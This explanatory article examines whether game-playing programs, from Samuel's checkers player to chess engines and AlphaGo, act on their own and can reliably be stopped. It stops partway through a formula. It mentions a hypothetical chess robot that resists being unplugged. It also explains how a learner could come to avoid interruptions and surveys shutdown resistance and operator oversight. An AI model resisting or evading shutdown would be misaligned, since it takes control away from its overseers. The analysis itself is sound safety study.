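# Whether game-playing AI systems act on their own and can be reliably shut down

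## What it means to act on one's own and to be shut down

Game-playing AI systems are computer programs that choose moves in games such as checkers, chess, Go and video games. Games suit research well because the rules are explicit, the result is clear, and a program can easily play many thousands of times. The programs choose their moves without advice, and some play better than the people who wrote them. Since 1960, writers have therefore used them as examples when debating whether a machine can act on its own in any sense that matters and whether its owner can count on being able to stop it. In one well-known thought experiment, a chess robot resists being unplugged because it cannot win once unplugged. The debate also has practical importance because companies now run language models as agents that operate computers with little supervision.

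"Autonomous" and "shut down" are both used loosely. People call a thermostat, a self-driving car, and a province with its own parliament autonomous. Shutting down a program may mean closing its window or cutting the power to the building. Distinguishing these meanings makes disputes about particular game programs easier to follow.

### How a game-playing program runs

Any game-playing program runs in a loop in which it observes the state of the game, chooses an action and carries it out. *Intelligent Agents*, the second chapter of Russell and Norvig's (1995) textbook on artificial intelligence, presents this loop as a skeleton program of a few lines. The program receives one percept (whatever its input shows at that moment), updates its memory, chooses the best action, records the choice and returns the action for the machine to execute. The skeleton cannot start itself, so something else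 has to call it at every turn. It also contains no goal, because Russell and Norvig treat success as a standard that outside observers set and measure.

Tic-tac-toe can illustrate the remaining terms. The program's action set is the list of all the moves it can make, which here are the empty squares. There are nine at the start and fewer after each turn. An episode is one game, from the empty board to the end. The policy is the rule the program uses to pick a square in each position. A programmer can write the policy by hand or have the program work it out by search. The classical minimax method, for example, looks ahead through the possible continuations and picks the move with the best outcome, assuming the opponent replies perfectly. A minimax player never improves. According to the online demonstration *Tic-Tac-Toe*, it plays the same way against every opponent, so it cannot exploit a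 weak opponent's mistakes.

Reinforcement learning arrives at a policy by trial and error. The program receives a reward, a number that registers how well things went (here 1 for a win and 0 for a loss or a draw), and adjusts its play so as to gather more of it. Many such programs keep a value estimate for each position, i.e. a prediction of future reward, which in this game amounts to the chance of winning from there. A tutorial on HackerNoon starts every won position at 1, every lost or drawn one at 0 and all the others at 0.5, and then corrects the estimates during play by a simple rule:

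new V(s) = V(s) + α × [V(s′) − V(s)]

Here s is a position, s′ the position that followed it, V the estimate and α the learning rate, which sets the size of each correction. If α is 0.1 and the program wins a game, the estimate for the position just before the win rises from 0.5 to 0.5 + 0.1 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.55. When a later game reaches that position again, the estimate for the position before it rises from 0.5 to 0.505. Over many games, wins and losses affect the estimates for earlier and earlier positions. The program mostly takes the move that leads to the highest estimate, but occasionally tries another because it would otherwise never learn whether a neglected move is better.

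When people say that such a program "wants" to win, the word refers only to the table of numbers. In their survey *Intelligent Agents*, Wooldridge and Jennings (1995) repeat an example from the computer scientist Yoav Shoham. One can coherently describe a light switch as a very cooperative agent that transmits current whenever it believes that we want it to. But the description is useless, because we understand the mechanism well enough to do without it. Wooldridge and Jennings add that talk of beliefs and desires may be the only practical way to predict the behavior of very complex systems.

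### Three senses of autonomy

A system is autonomous in the weakest sense if it chooses its actions without human direction. The tic-tac-toe program is fully autonomous in this sense, because nobody tells it where to play during a game.

Acting on one's own can also mean starting activity without a command. The tic-tac-toe program does not do this, since it waits until someone opens it and begins a game. Scheduled programs are a borderline case. In *Is it an Agent, or just a Program?*, Franklin and Graesser (1996) give the example of a payroll program that starts itself on a certain day of the month, following a standing command that someone gave earlier. A clearer example is a system that begins work nobody has ordered. Wooldridge and Jennings imagined a digital assistant that finds an email accepting its user's paper for a conference and, "without prompting", begins to look into travel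 arrangements.

In the most demanding sense, acting on one's own means setting or changing one's own goals, which is easy to confuse with finding the means to a given goal. A chess program that goes after an undefended pawn has found a subgoal that helps it win. A learning program constantly revises its value estimates, but it does so using a reward that the designer set and the program doesn't change. A program would be changing its own goal if, for example, it started playing for long games instead of wins when nobody had altered its reward.

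Published definitions do not match these distinctions exactly. Wooldridge and Jennings describe autonomous agents as operating "without the direct intervention of humans or others" and having some control over their actions and internal state, which is close to choosing actions without a human. They list "taking the initiative" separately, as pro-activeness, so by their definitions a system may have a good deal of autonomy and little initiative.

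Franklin and Graesser wanted to distinguish agents from ordinary programs. They define an autonomous agent as a system that is part of an environment, senses it and acts on it over time, "in pursuit of its own agenda", and so affects what it will sense later. An ordinary payroll program doesn't meet this definition, because its output does not normally affect its later input and it runs once and then sits idle. A thermostat does meet it, as they concede. A tic-tac-toe program arguably does too, at least with respect to the board, because every mark it places changes the position it faces next. Franklin and Graesser count goals that somebody else has designed in as part of a system's "own agenda", so a system can meet their definition without ever having set a goal.

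Russell and Norvig instead judge a system's autonomy by how far its behaviour depends on its own experience rather than on knowledge the designer built in. A clockmaker who foresaw the owner's trip to Australia could add a mechanism that resets the hands on the right day. The clock would then show the correct time, but the intelligence would seem to be the clockmaker's. Similarly, a chess player that looked up every move in a prebuilt table (of about 35<sup>100</sup> entries, by their estimate) would have no autonomy, however well it played. In a footnote, they set aside the more usual meaning of autonomy, "not under the immediate control of a human", as weaker than theirs.

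By this test the tic-tac-toe learner is more autonomous than the minimax player, although both choose every move and neither can begin a game. The test is a poor guide to who controls a system. It is relevant to shutdown in one respect, because a system could acquire behaviour through experience that its designer never built in.

### AlphaGo beside more general systems

*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) replaces the yes-or-no question with four scales from 0 to 5. Autonomy is the capacity to act without external direction or control. Efficacy combines how much a system can change its surroundings with how consequential those surroundings are. Goal complexity rises from a single direct aim to many subgoals that the system must balance and sequence. Generality is the breadth of tasks the system can handle. The paper rates four systems on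 these scales, including DeepMind's Go program, AlphaGo.

| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 (chat only) | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (with tools) | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Waymo self-driving car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

AlphaGo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a language model that can operate a browser and other software, both receive a Level 3 rating for autonomy. A Level 3 system performs most tasks independently but relies on its principal (the person or organisation it acts for) for critical decisions. AlphaGo evaluates positions and chooses all of its moves without oversight, but people must start and end its games, handle technical trouble and follow tournament protocol. The rating therefore combines two things that are better kept separate, whether a system chooses its own moves and whether it starts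 its own games.

The two systems differ on the other scales. AlphaGo acts only inside a simulated game, where it can affect the result but not the rules, and it pursues one goal, maximizing its probability of winning. Claude with tools can send commands to other programs and coordinate several goals at once.

These ratings are the judgement of Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, who describe the efficacy levels as heuristics. Both language models in the table date from 2024 or earlier. The researchers stress that the same underlying model may rate very differently once somebody connects it to new tools or puts it in a new environment. Their highest autonomy level is for systems that perform all tasks without oversight or control. They consider this undesirable unless developers contain the system's effects, limit its capabilities and align it robustly.

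Their generality scale also helps define a narrow system. A level 1 system masters one task, such as a single game, and can't transfer that skill even to closely related tasks. Level 2 covers a family of tasks with a common structure, such as board games. Level 3 covers several domains that call for different cognitive abilities, and level 5 covers the entire range of human cognitive tasks. A narrow system is a program that developers have built or trained for one game or a small family of games. A general agent carries out many kinds of task through tools or a computer, and today it is usually a language model that an ordinary program runs in a loop. There is no sharp boundary between the two. A program that plays dozens of board games is broader than a chess engine and much narrower than a chatbot.

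Narrow systems often fail abruptly at the limits of what they were designed for. *Designing Agents*, a section of a textbook on artificial intelligence, describes the extreme case as an agent that works well where its designer intended and is helpless elsewhere, like a thermostat. A narrow system can still be complex, and it can be a physical machine. Russell and Norvig compare a physical robot that inspects parts on a conveyor belt and can only accept or reject them with a program that flies a detailed simulator of a Boeing 747 and must choose among many actions in real time.

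### What it takes to stop a program

A word processor illustrates the two ways of stopping software. When the user clicks the cross in the corner of the window, the operating system sends the program a request to close. The program's own code then typically checks for unsaved work, offers to save it and exits. This is a cooperative stop, which depends on the program processing the request and acting on it. If the program has frozen, it doesn't process the request and the window stays open. The user then opens the task manager and ends the process, i.e. the running copy of the program. The operating system takes back the memory and processor time without running any of the program's code. This is a forced stop, as is cutting the power. Linux and macOS have a separate signal for each kind of stop. A program may intercept or ignore SIGTERM, which requests termination, but it cannot intercept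 SIGKILL, which forces it.

A forced stop loses the user's unsaved work, so people usually try a cooperative stop first. A forced stop also requires access to the machine. Franklin and Graesser wrote in 1996 that some human can pull the plug on a software agent, "but not always", since an agent may move from computer to computer across the internet and its user may be unable to call it back.

Shutdown resistance is any behaviour that prevents, delays or ignores a stop. The term implies no motive, so it also covers a frozen word processor that will not close. Shutdown can fail in many ways, so whether the operator can shut a system down is four separate questions, and a system may do well on one and badly on another.

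A stop command does not always end the process. It may finish the current game and leave the program running, or close a window while the process continues in the background. A supervising program may also restart a process that has exited, as many servers are designed to do. None of this requires the system to be intelligent, and an operator can check for it by looking at the list of running processes.

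Whether a system could interfere with its own shutdown depends on the actions available to it. A tic-tac-toe program can only choose among nine squares, and no choice affects the operating system, however well the program plays. An agent that can type commands into a computer may be able to copy or restart its own process unless the operator has blocked those actions, though it will not necessarily do so.

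A system can learn to resist shutdown only if its experience connects interruptions with reward. Suppose the operator often closes the tic-tac-toe program mid-game. If the training procedure discards unfinished games, the program learns nothing from the interruptions. If the procedure scores unfinished games as losses, the estimate for an interrupted position falls, from 0.5 to 0.45 at the learning rate used above. The program will then begin to avoid positions where the operator tends to interrupt, even though it has no representation of an operator or an off-switch. Researchers call a learning agent safely interruptible when interruptions do not teach it to avoid or seek them. A program whose policy no longer changes after training cannot learn either behavior during use, although it may have learned one during training.

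Reliable shutdown also depends on whether the operator knows in time that a stop is needed. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel contrast a financial adviser that can only recommend trades with one that executes transactions worth millions of dollars. A person reads the recommendation before any trade is made. If the system trades by itself, a stop that comes a minute late may end the process but leave the trades in place. Operators can often reset a simulated environment, but actions in the physical world may be irreversible. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel therefore suggest that periodic review may be enough for agents with restricted autonomy, while highly autonomous agents may need continuous monitoring and a means of override.

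## Samuel's checkers program and the dispute of 1960

In 1960, people were already arguing about whether an operator would know in time that a machine needed stopping. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, the mathematician Norbert Wiener (1960) warned that learning machines could outrun the people in charge of them. One of his main examples was a program that played checkers (draughts in Britain). Arthur Samuel of IBM, who wrote the program, replied in the same journal, *Science*, four months later. Both men accepted that the program had learned to beat Samuel, but they disagreed about what this implied for human control.

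### How the program played and learned

Samuel worked on machine learning in his spare time. His first checkers program ran in 1952. A version that learned followed in 1955, and he showed it on television in February 1956. *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1959) describes a version for the IBM 704 computer. Samuel preferred checkers to chess because its simpler rules let him concentrate on learning.

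A complete search of a checkers game would involve about 10<sup>40</sup> choices of move, so the program looked only a few moves ahead. It listed its legal moves, the possible replies to each, and so on. It usually searched at least three moves deep, and further where a capture was pending, up to a limit of 20. It then scored the final positions and worked backwards to choose a move by the minimax method.

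The program scored a position by measuring features, such as how many squares a side could move to or how many of its ordinary pieces stood in the centre, multiplying each by a weight and adding the results. It counted material separately, with a king worth one and a half ordinary pieces. Samuel supplied 38 features, of which the program used 16 at a time, and left the program to find the weights.

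Samuel's program learned by playing against itself as two players, Alpha and Beta. At each turn, Alpha compared the score it had saved at its previous turn with the score its look-ahead now produced. If the saved score was 12, say, and the new one was 20, the saved score had been too low, so the program gave more weight to the features that had counted in Alpha's favour. The tic-tac-toe learner described earlier also corrects an earlier estimate towards a later one, but it keeps a separate number for every position. Samuel's program adjusted a few weights that applied to all positions, so it could use its experience on boards it had never seen.

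Beta's weights stayed fixed during a game. When Alpha won, the program copied Alpha's weights to Beta. When Alpha had lost a set number of games, usually three, the program set Alpha's leading weight to zero to get it out of what was presumably a dead end.

Samuel also tested a simpler method, rote learning, in which the program stored positions with their scores. If a three-move search ended on a stored position whose score came from an earlier three-move search, the program in effect looked six moves ahead. With about 53,000 stored positions, this version played a very good opening and a mediocre middle game.

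The learning procedure could not change the material term. Samuel decided that having more pieces than the opponent was good, and he described that decision as one of the instructions that defined the machine's task. With the term's sign reversed, the program would play "give-away" checkers, in which each side tries to lose its pieces, and practice would only make it better at losing them. Fixing the term also prevented a trivial solution. Alpha adjusted its weights to make its present scores agree with its later ones, and a program could achieve perfect agreement by just counting the squares on the board, since their number never changes. The program therefore chose its own moves and worked out its own subgoals, but Samuel set its goal.

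### What the program could do that Samuel could not

Samuel reported that a computer could learn, in 8 or 10 hours of machine time, to play better checkers than the person who wrote its program. His detailed results were more modest. In a first series of 28 games, the learning was erratic. At least 20 different features held the largest weight at some point, and two later returned to the top with their signs reversed. Some fairly good amateurs who played the machine during this series called it "tricky but beatable". After Samuel revised the procedure, Alpha won 18 of the next 28 games against Beta, lost four and drew six. In *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II*, Samuel acknowledged that the program still could not outplay masters, even after later improvements.

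Samuel could not write down good weights himself. After 42 games and 1,039 sets of adjustments, the largest weight was on a feature relating mobility to control of the centre, and the next largest was on one for kings in the centre. Some of the features were unrelated to ordinary checkers lore, and Samuel had found them more or less by accident. He had also tried and failed to define some concepts that experts seemed to use.

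According to Burck (1964), in *Will the computer outwit man?*, Samuel attributed the program's success to memory, accuracy and speed, which let it complete in seconds a "detailed but unimaginative analysis" that would take a person years. He did not think the machine knew anything a person could not know. Accounts differ on whether the program kept its advantage over Samuel. Wiener, in *God and Golem, Inc*, finished in 1963, wrote that Samuel was no checkers expert to begin with and could beat the program again after some instruction and practice. A year later Burck wrote that it "now consistently beats him". They may have been describing different versions of the program.

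### Wiener's argument

Wiener argued that machines like Samuel's checkers program "most definitely escape from the completely effective control" of their makers. The program beat its programmer after 10 to 20 hours of play, and people who had played against it found originality both in its tactics and in the weights behind its strategy. Wiener used it as a counterexample to the belief, held by many people, that a machine can produce only what someone has put into it and that its owner can therefore interfere with it at any time.

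Wiener granted that people may eventually be able to understand any machine they build, but he argued that this understanding may come too late to be useful if it takes longer than the machine needs to finish its task. Similarly, a driver who needs a second to react may hit a wall before reacting. Wiener thought that automatic programming makes the problem worse, because the designer and the operator no longer follow many of the stages by which the machine reaches its conclusions.

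Wiener then argued that to intervene, a person needs a working brake and must know when to use it. He compared the operator to a patient with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles and motor nerves may be sound but who cannot stand because he cannot sense his body's position. If a machine handles incoming data faster than its operators can, he wrote, "we may not know, until too late, when to turn it off".

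Wiener gave the example of a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity. The owner may go bankrupt with a huge stock of unsaleable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. A military machine that learns from war games could do far more damage. If the rules for winning the game do not match what the country wants, the machine may find a policy that wins on points but sacrifices national survival. Wiener concluded that anyone who starts a process too fast and irrevocable to correct had better be sure that its purpose is the one they really want. He had expressed a similar view in a 1949 draft article for *The New York Times*, quoted in Pessimists Archive's *The Original AI Doomer*, where he predicted that machines would do what people ask and not what they ought to ask.

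None of this requires a machine that resists. The bottle factory would presumably stop as soon as its owner ordered it to. Wiener came closest to describing a disobedient machine when he compared machines to slaves. Owners want slaves to be both intelligent and subservient, he wrote, but complete intelligence does not go with complete subservience. Clever Greek slaves must often have dominated their Roman masters, and he thought that increasingly capable machines brought a similar dominance nearer. He described no mechanism by which a checkers program could come to behave that way. In 1964, in U.S. News & World Report's *Machines Smarter Than Men?*, he said the danger lay in human "intellectual laziness". He called a takeover by thinking robots science fiction, unless people left everything to the machines.

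### Samuel's reply

Samuel's refutation appeared in *Science* on 16 September 1960. In a passage reproduced in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, he wrote that a machine "is not a genie" and "does not possess a will". He argued that, apart from the occasional malfunction, nothing comes out of a machine that people have not put in, and that any intentions it seems to have are either the programmer's own or subsidiary ones that follow from those by rules the programmer specified. He thought anyone who denied this had to believe either in magic or that the human will is an illusion.

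This describes Samuel's own program well. When it manoeuvred for the centre, it was pursuing an intermediate aim that had been associated with better positions, and its standard for "better" came from the rules of checkers and the material term Samuel had fixed. Wiener later conceded that the designer had built in the machine's unexpected intelligence "in one sense", but added that Samuel could not have foreseen all of its new habits, since otherwise he could have beaten it easily. Both claims are true of the program, since Samuel was talking about where its behaviour came from and Wiener about whether anybody could predict it.

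Samuel's point does not address the argument about speed. The machinery in the bottle factory has no will and only the aim its owner gave it, yet it still ruins the owner. The war machine that wins on points also pursues a derived intention in exactly Samuel's sense, because it derives its policy from the rule for victory that people wrote. Samuel's remark about give-away checkers illustrates the same danger on a small scale, since a single wrong sign makes the program get steadily better at the wrong task as it learns.

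### Dennett's chess computer

The exchange left open what people mean when they say that a game program wants something. The philosopher Daniel Dennett addressed this question in his paper *Intentional Systems* (1971), which considered how a person might predict a chess computer's moves. Someone who knows the program can take what Dennett called the design stance and work out what its design will make it do. One could also take the physical stance and apply the laws of nature to the machine's physical state, but for a chess computer the calculation would be hopelessly long. The best chess programs of the time were already too complex for even their designers to predict from the design. An opponent therefore did better to take the intentional stance, which meant assuming that the computer had certain information and the goal of winning, and asking which move would be most rational.

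For Dennett, treating the computer as a rational opponent is a practical decision, and its success does not show that the computer really has beliefs and desires. Someone who treats the machine this way while playing against it can treat it as a design while improving it and as a physical object while repairing it. Wiener had noticed something similar in correspondence chess, where a player soon forms a picture of an opponent's "chess personality" from the moves alone.

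On this view, Samuel and his opponents could describe the same program differently without contradicting each other. Samuel knew the design and traced every apparent intention back to it. Someone playing against the program had good reason to say that it wanted to reach the centre, because this helped predict its next move. That doesn't show that such descriptions would also help predict how the program would respond to being switched off. When the player in Dennett's chess example ascribes a want to the machine to predict its moves, this doesn't establish that the machine has a reason to protect itself, as later writers have argued any machine with a goal does.

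### Whether the program was ever hard to stop

Samuel's description of the program suggests that it was easy to stop. It took about 30 seconds per move, displayed the move on the console lights, printed it, and then waited for the opponent to answer by console switches or punched cards. Samuel sometimes had it play six games at once so that the computer would not sit idle while people were thinking. It conceded when it predicted that it would lose. The operator could change its search limits by hand, suspend learning to test it, or restore an earlier set of weights if learning went wrong. One of the sample games that Samuel printed ended with the note "Terminated Manually".

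Samuel's program also had no obvious way to learn to avoid interruption. Its outputs were checkers moves, and its features described only pieces and squares. When a self-play game ended early, the program compared the two sides' positions and credited whichever was ahead, so stopping a game did not automatically count as a loss.

Wiener was right that nobody could follow the program's calculations as they happened. Scoring one position took 7.5 milliseconds, so the program could score at most 4,000 in half a minute. But these calculations produced a single checkers move, and nothing more happened until somebody replied, which gave a person time to study the position for an hour. Samuel could also inspect what the program had learned, because it regularly printed its 12 leading features. He lacked "completely effective control" in the sense that he could not dictate or foresee good play, but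 he could still end the game whenever he liked.

Samuel's tests included a small case of the late discovery that worried Wiener. During part of the second series, a programming error disabled the procedure by which Beta took over Alpha's weights. The tests continued with the fault in place, so Samuel could not strictly compare the two series. The harm from an operator's ignorance depends on what the machine can do before anyone notices. In a bottle factory, a fault that went unnoticed for as long might have been expensive.

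### Samuel's later comments

By 1964 Samuel expected programs that would modify their own rules, write other programs and even design more powerful machines. According to Burck, Samuel insisted that they would do so only after people had shown them how, and that human control would grow with human understanding. He admitted one apparent exception, a machine as complex as the brain that acted independently of its builders. He thought anyone building it was about as likely as every American having a heart attack on the same night.

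That reassurance fits the kind of program Samuel wrote. In 1959 he had distinguished his method, which builds in a structure for learning particular things, from one that uses rewards and punishments to shape a randomly connected network. He thought the network approach would take much longer to become practical. Engineers have since used it widely, and they often cannot explain in detail how a trained network arrives at its output. They can therefore no longer rely on understanding a program to control it in the way he expected.

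In 1981 Samuel drafted comments on a 1952 paper of Wiener's for the mathematician P. R. Masani. Samuel (1981) accused Wiener of developing an "almost paranoid obsession with the dangers of automation" and judged his fears "largely unjustified". He much preferred the 1952 paper, in which Wiener had written that the danger came from human "stupidities and shortcomings" embodied in machines and not from any independent will. Samuel thought this conclusion still valid, so the two men had been closer on the question of will than their exchange in *Science* suggests. Samuel also wrote that computers were a million times faster than the brain, but he did not discuss whether an operator could keep up with them.

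## How chess and Go programs are started and stopped

Samuel's checkers program printed its move and waited for a person to answer. A modern chess engine also waits, but for lines of text from a separate program, which chess programmers call the GUI (graphical user interface). The engine only calculates moves, while the GUI displays the board, runs the clocks and tells the engine when to calculate. The rules for these messages therefore largely determine what starts and stops an engine.

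### A session under the Universal Chess Interface

Many engines follow the Universal Chess Interface (UCI). Meyer-Kahlen (2004), in *Extension of the UCI protocol*, presented a revision he had worked out with two other engine programmers. *Description of the universal chess interface (UCI)* (2006) specifies that an engine "should never start calculating or pondering without receiving a 'go' command first" and must be able to read new commands while it is calculating.

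The table follows the specification's own sample session, shortened, with a final "quit" added.

| Line of text | Sender | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| uci | GUI | Use this protocol |
| id name Shredder, then uciok | Engine | Gives its name and confirms |
| isready | GUI | Has the engine finished setting up? |
| readyok | Engine | It has |
| position startpos moves e2e4 e7e5 | GUI | Set up the board after one move by each side |
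| go infinite | GUI | Start searching, with no time limit |
| info score cp 20 depth 3 nodes 423 time 15 pv f1c4 g8f6 b1c3 | Engine | Progress report |
| stop | GUI | End the search |
| bestmove g1f3 ponder d8f6 | Engine | The chosen move and the expected reply |
| quit | GUI | End the program |

The progress report shows that the engine has looked three half-moves ahead and examined 423 positions in 15 milliseconds. The engine rates White 0.2 pawns ahead and lists the best line it has found so far.

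After "stop", the engine reports a move and goes back to waiting, but its process keeps running until it receives "quit". Both commands rely on the engine to comply. The protocol also provides for a forced stop at startup, when the GUI kills an engine that does not answer "uciok" within a certain time.

In an ordinary game, the GUI rarely needs to send "stop". It includes the time left on both clocks in the "go" command, and the engine sets its own search time, sends its move and waits for the next "go". The GUI can also set a fixed limit, such as a number of positions or milliseconds. With "go infinite", which people use for analysis, the engine has to keep searching until someone stops it.

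Strong engines also ponder, which means they think during the opponent's turn. Under UCI, this also requires a command. The GUI sends the position as it would stand after the reply the engine expects, followed by "go ponder". If the opponent plays that reply, the GUI sends "ponderhit" and the engine keeps thinking, now on its own time. If the opponent plays something else, the work is useless. In *UCI*, a thread on the chess programming forum TalkChess, Brausch (2025) asked what happens then. Steve Maughan, another engine programmer, answered that the GUI is responsible for sending "stop" and then the real position.

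Under UCI, an engine that is pondering or searching without limit must not end its search on its own, even if it has found a forced checkmate and has nothing left to calculate. Maughan called this the protocol's main weakness. His engine, Juggernaut, handles it with a loop that sleeps until a command arrives.

### The older XBoard protocol

XBoard is a GUI that originally controlled GNU Chess by sending it the commands a person would type. *Chess Engine Communication Protocol* (Mann and Muller, 2009) describes the rules that grew out of this. They give the engine more of a standing instruction than UCI does. The command "new" starts a game with the engine playing Black. Each time a move arrives, the engine starts its clock, thinks and answers, without needing a separate "go". If the user has switched on pondering with the command "hard", the engine can also think during the opponent's turns.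 After the command "force", the engine checks that incoming moves are legal but neither thinks nor plays.

An XBoard engine therefore starts each search without a separate order, rather like the scheduled payroll program, because one order covers the whole game.

The XBoard protocol is also more lenient about stopping. A question mark tells the engine to move at once, but Mann and Muller allow engines to ignore it, in which case the "Move Now" item in XBoard's menu does nothing. This can cause trouble later. In the TalkChess thread *Problem with arena 3.5.1*, an engine author wrote that after he declared a game drawn while his engine was still thinking, the engine made no move in the next game. Two other XBoard engines had the same problem, but a UCI engine did not. The programmer Rasmus Althoff pointed to the optional question mark and contrasted it with UCI's mandatory "stop".

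To make an engine exit on Unix systems, XBoard sends "quit" and, shortly afterwards, the termination signal SIGTERM, "to make sure it goes away". Mann and Muller advise developers to make an engine ignore SIGTERM if the signal causes problems and the engine responds reliably to "quit". Such an engine ignores the signal only because its developer wanted to avoid those problems. If a later bug breaks its handling of "quit", neither request will end the process, and the user or a controlling program has to force it to stop. The Python library documented in python-chess' *UCI engine communication* lets a controlling program kill the engine's process.

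### How a search obeys "stop"

A program examining millions of positions will respond to a command only if it has been written to check for one during the search. Stockfish, a leading open-source engine, uses a shared flag, which is a value in memory that one part of the program can set and the others can read.

Stockfish reads commands in a loop that runs alongside the search. When "stop" or "quit" arrives, the loop calls the same function, which sets a flag telling the search to halt. After "quit", the loop also ends so that the program can exit. The search checks the flag at each position below the starting one. Once the flag is set, the search stops expanding the current position and returns a placeholder score to the step that called it. That step then returns to the one before it, and so on until the whole search has ended.

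An engine stopped mid-search still has a usable move because it searches in rounds. It looks one half-move ahead, then two, then three, and keeps a ranked list of moves from each round. If the "stop" command interrupts round 20, the engine can use the list from round 19.

The search can also set the flag itself when time runs out. To save computation, Stockfish reads the clock once every 512 calls instead of at every position. At a million positions a second, that is about once every half a millisecond. The code skips the time limit during pondering, because only the GUI may end that kind of search. If the engine reaches its maximum depth first, it runs an empty loop until a command arrives.

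Stockfish treats the end of its input as a "quit" command. If the GUI crashes and the connection closes, the engine shuts down instead of continuing to run unattended.

Other engines check less often. A comment in *search.c*, from Debian's copy of the source code for the Crafty engine, describes checking the clock and the operator's keyboard about once a second. This interval matters little for chess, but an operator cannot count on a cooperative stop taking effect any sooner. All of these methods fail if the search gets stuck in a faulty loop that never reaches the code that makes the check.

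### Engines that miss the command

Roland Chastain's engine, Alouette, had no code for the "stop" command. In *Explanation of the Cute Chess message 'connection stalls'*, Chastain (2019) reported that a tournament program had begun showing this message after he made the engine search more deeply. He did not suspect a crash, because the engine produced a move after about a minute and a half when he ran it by hand. His tournament settings allowed 40 seconds for 40 moves. Althoff read the source code and found that Alouette did not recognise "stop", which Chastain had not yet implemented, so it kept calculating past its time limit.

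Engines may also stop too early. In *Formalizing the Universal Chess Interface*, a TalkChess discussion from December 2022, a programmer who posts as expositor tested several engines on a position where White can give checkmate in one move. After "go infinite", eight of them announced the move almost instantly instead of waiting for "stop". Fulvio, in the same discussion, called this "sad, but understandable", since many engines are hobby projects and the protocol is not the enjoyable part. Althoff showed that his own engine, given the same position, examined 156 positions and reached its maximum depth of 42 half-moves in about two milliseconds, then waited for more than eight seconds until he typed "stop".

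Early stopping makes the state of the engine harder to follow. The reply "bestmove" also acknowledges that the engine has stopped, so a GUI could confirm that the search was over by sending "stop" and waiting for "bestmove". Fulvio explained that GUI authors often do not make their programs wait, because an engine that answers early may already have sent its reply. A slow engine may then still be analysing an old position after the user has moved on.

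Participants in the discussion also disagreed about what "stopped" means. A GUI may send "stop" and then immediately "isready", while the engine is still winding down. The specification requires an engine to answer "isready" at once during a search, and expositor asked whether it should do so in this case or wait until it had really stopped. H. G. Muller, who co-wrote the XBoard document, saw no ambiguity. In his view, an engine is no longer "calculating" once it has received "stop" and is merely processing that command, so it should answer "isready" when it can accept the next one. expositor objected that the specification never defines "calculating" and that the word suggests what the engine is actually doing. The difference can matter to the operator because a processor may still be working on a search that has officially ended.

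Althoff described a subtler failure that he had seen in several engines. These have one thread (a part of a program that runs alongside the others) for reading input, and it throws away most commands that arrive during a search. The failure happens in the following order:

1. The engine sends its move, but the operating system pauses it before it can record that the search is over.
2. The GUI sends the next position and "go".
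3. The input thread wakes first, assumes that the search is still running and discards both commands.
4. The rest of the engine wakes and records that the search is over.

The GUI is now waiting for a move, and the engine is waiting for a command it has already discarded. The engine loses on time, yet it still answers "readyok" whenever the GUI sends "isready", so that reply is poor evidence that the rest of the program is working. If the engine discards only the position, it calculates a move for the previous position, which may be illegal in the current one. According to Althoff, this usually happens in tournaments that use all of a machine's processor cores.

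His own engine processes "stop", "quit" and "isready" immediately and queues everything else. Muller worried that the engine might then report that it was ready before it had processed earlier commands. He also considered a search that fails to stop, which he regarded as a crash, and doubted that such an engine could carry out "quit" properly either. A programmer worried about this could have the input thread wait for a limited time and then end the program.

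Invalid input can also crash an engine. In *I'm experiencing Stockfish 16.1 failing to respond* (2024), a user had sent Stockfish a position that gave Black the right to castle, although Black had only a king and eight pawns, with no rooks. Someone replied on the project's discussion page that Stockfish does crash on this input and that the user should correct the position. In the GUI, a crashed engine at first looks much like one that is running but ignoring commands, because both are silent, but the list of running processes shows whether the engine is still running.

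### Deep Blue and its operators

IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov by 3½ to 2½ in May 1997. It could examine more than 100 million positions a second but could not physically move the pieces. Three members of the IBM team, Feng-hsiung Hsu, Murray Campbell and Joe Hoane, took turns sitting opposite Kasparov, typing in his moves, reading Deep Blue's replies from a screen and playing them on the board. People could also decide whether to end a game. In the fifth game of their earlier match, in 1996, Kasparov offered a draw, but the IBM team turned it down and Kasparov went on to win.

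Deep Blue kept playing despite the best-known malfunction of the 1997 match. Late in the first game, it made a rook move that seemed pointless. In *The Signal and the Noise* (2012), the statistician Nate Silver reports Campbell's explanation that a bug had kept the program from settling on a move, and a fail-safe then picked one at random. The team fixed the bug before the next game. Accounts of the match also mention crashes, after which the operators restarted the program and play went on.

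The fail-safe kept the program playing instead of stopping it. This is reasonable in a chess game with a running clock, because a poor move usually does less harm than no move. But it also gave the operator no warning. The random move appeared on the screen like any other, and he played it. Wiener had worried about operators who learn too late that they should intervene, and here the operator carried out the faulty decision himself. The consequences were slight because Deep Blue was already losing.

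### AlphaGo, AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero

DeepMind's Go programs learned much more of their play than Deep Blue did. David Silver and colleagues described AlphaGo in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (2016). They trained a neural network to predict the moves of strong human players, then improved it by having it play against versions of itself. They trained a second network to estimate the chance of winning from a position. In March 2016 AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, four games to one. Aja Huang of DeepMind placed its stones on the board.

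*Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (Silver et al., 2017) describes AlphaGo Zero, which learned without human games. Its single network outputs a probability p for each possible move and a value estimate v between −1 (certain loss) and 1 (certain win). The network starts with random settings and improves by playing against itself.

Before each move in self-play, the program carries out 1,600 simulations. Each simulation follows a line of play from the current position, choosing at every step the move with the highest sum

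Q + U

Q is the average value estimate of the positions that earlier simulations reached through that move. U is a bonus that is large for moves the network considers promising and shrinks as the program explores them. When a simulation reaches a new position, the network evaluates it, and the program updates the averages for the moves that led to it. The search stops after 1,600 simulations in self-play and at a time limit in a match. The program then chooses among the moves according to how often it explored each one.

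When the game is over, the program labels every position in it with the result z, which is 1 if the player to move went on to win and −1 if that player lost. Training then adjusts the network to reduce

(z − v)² − π · log p + c‖θ‖²

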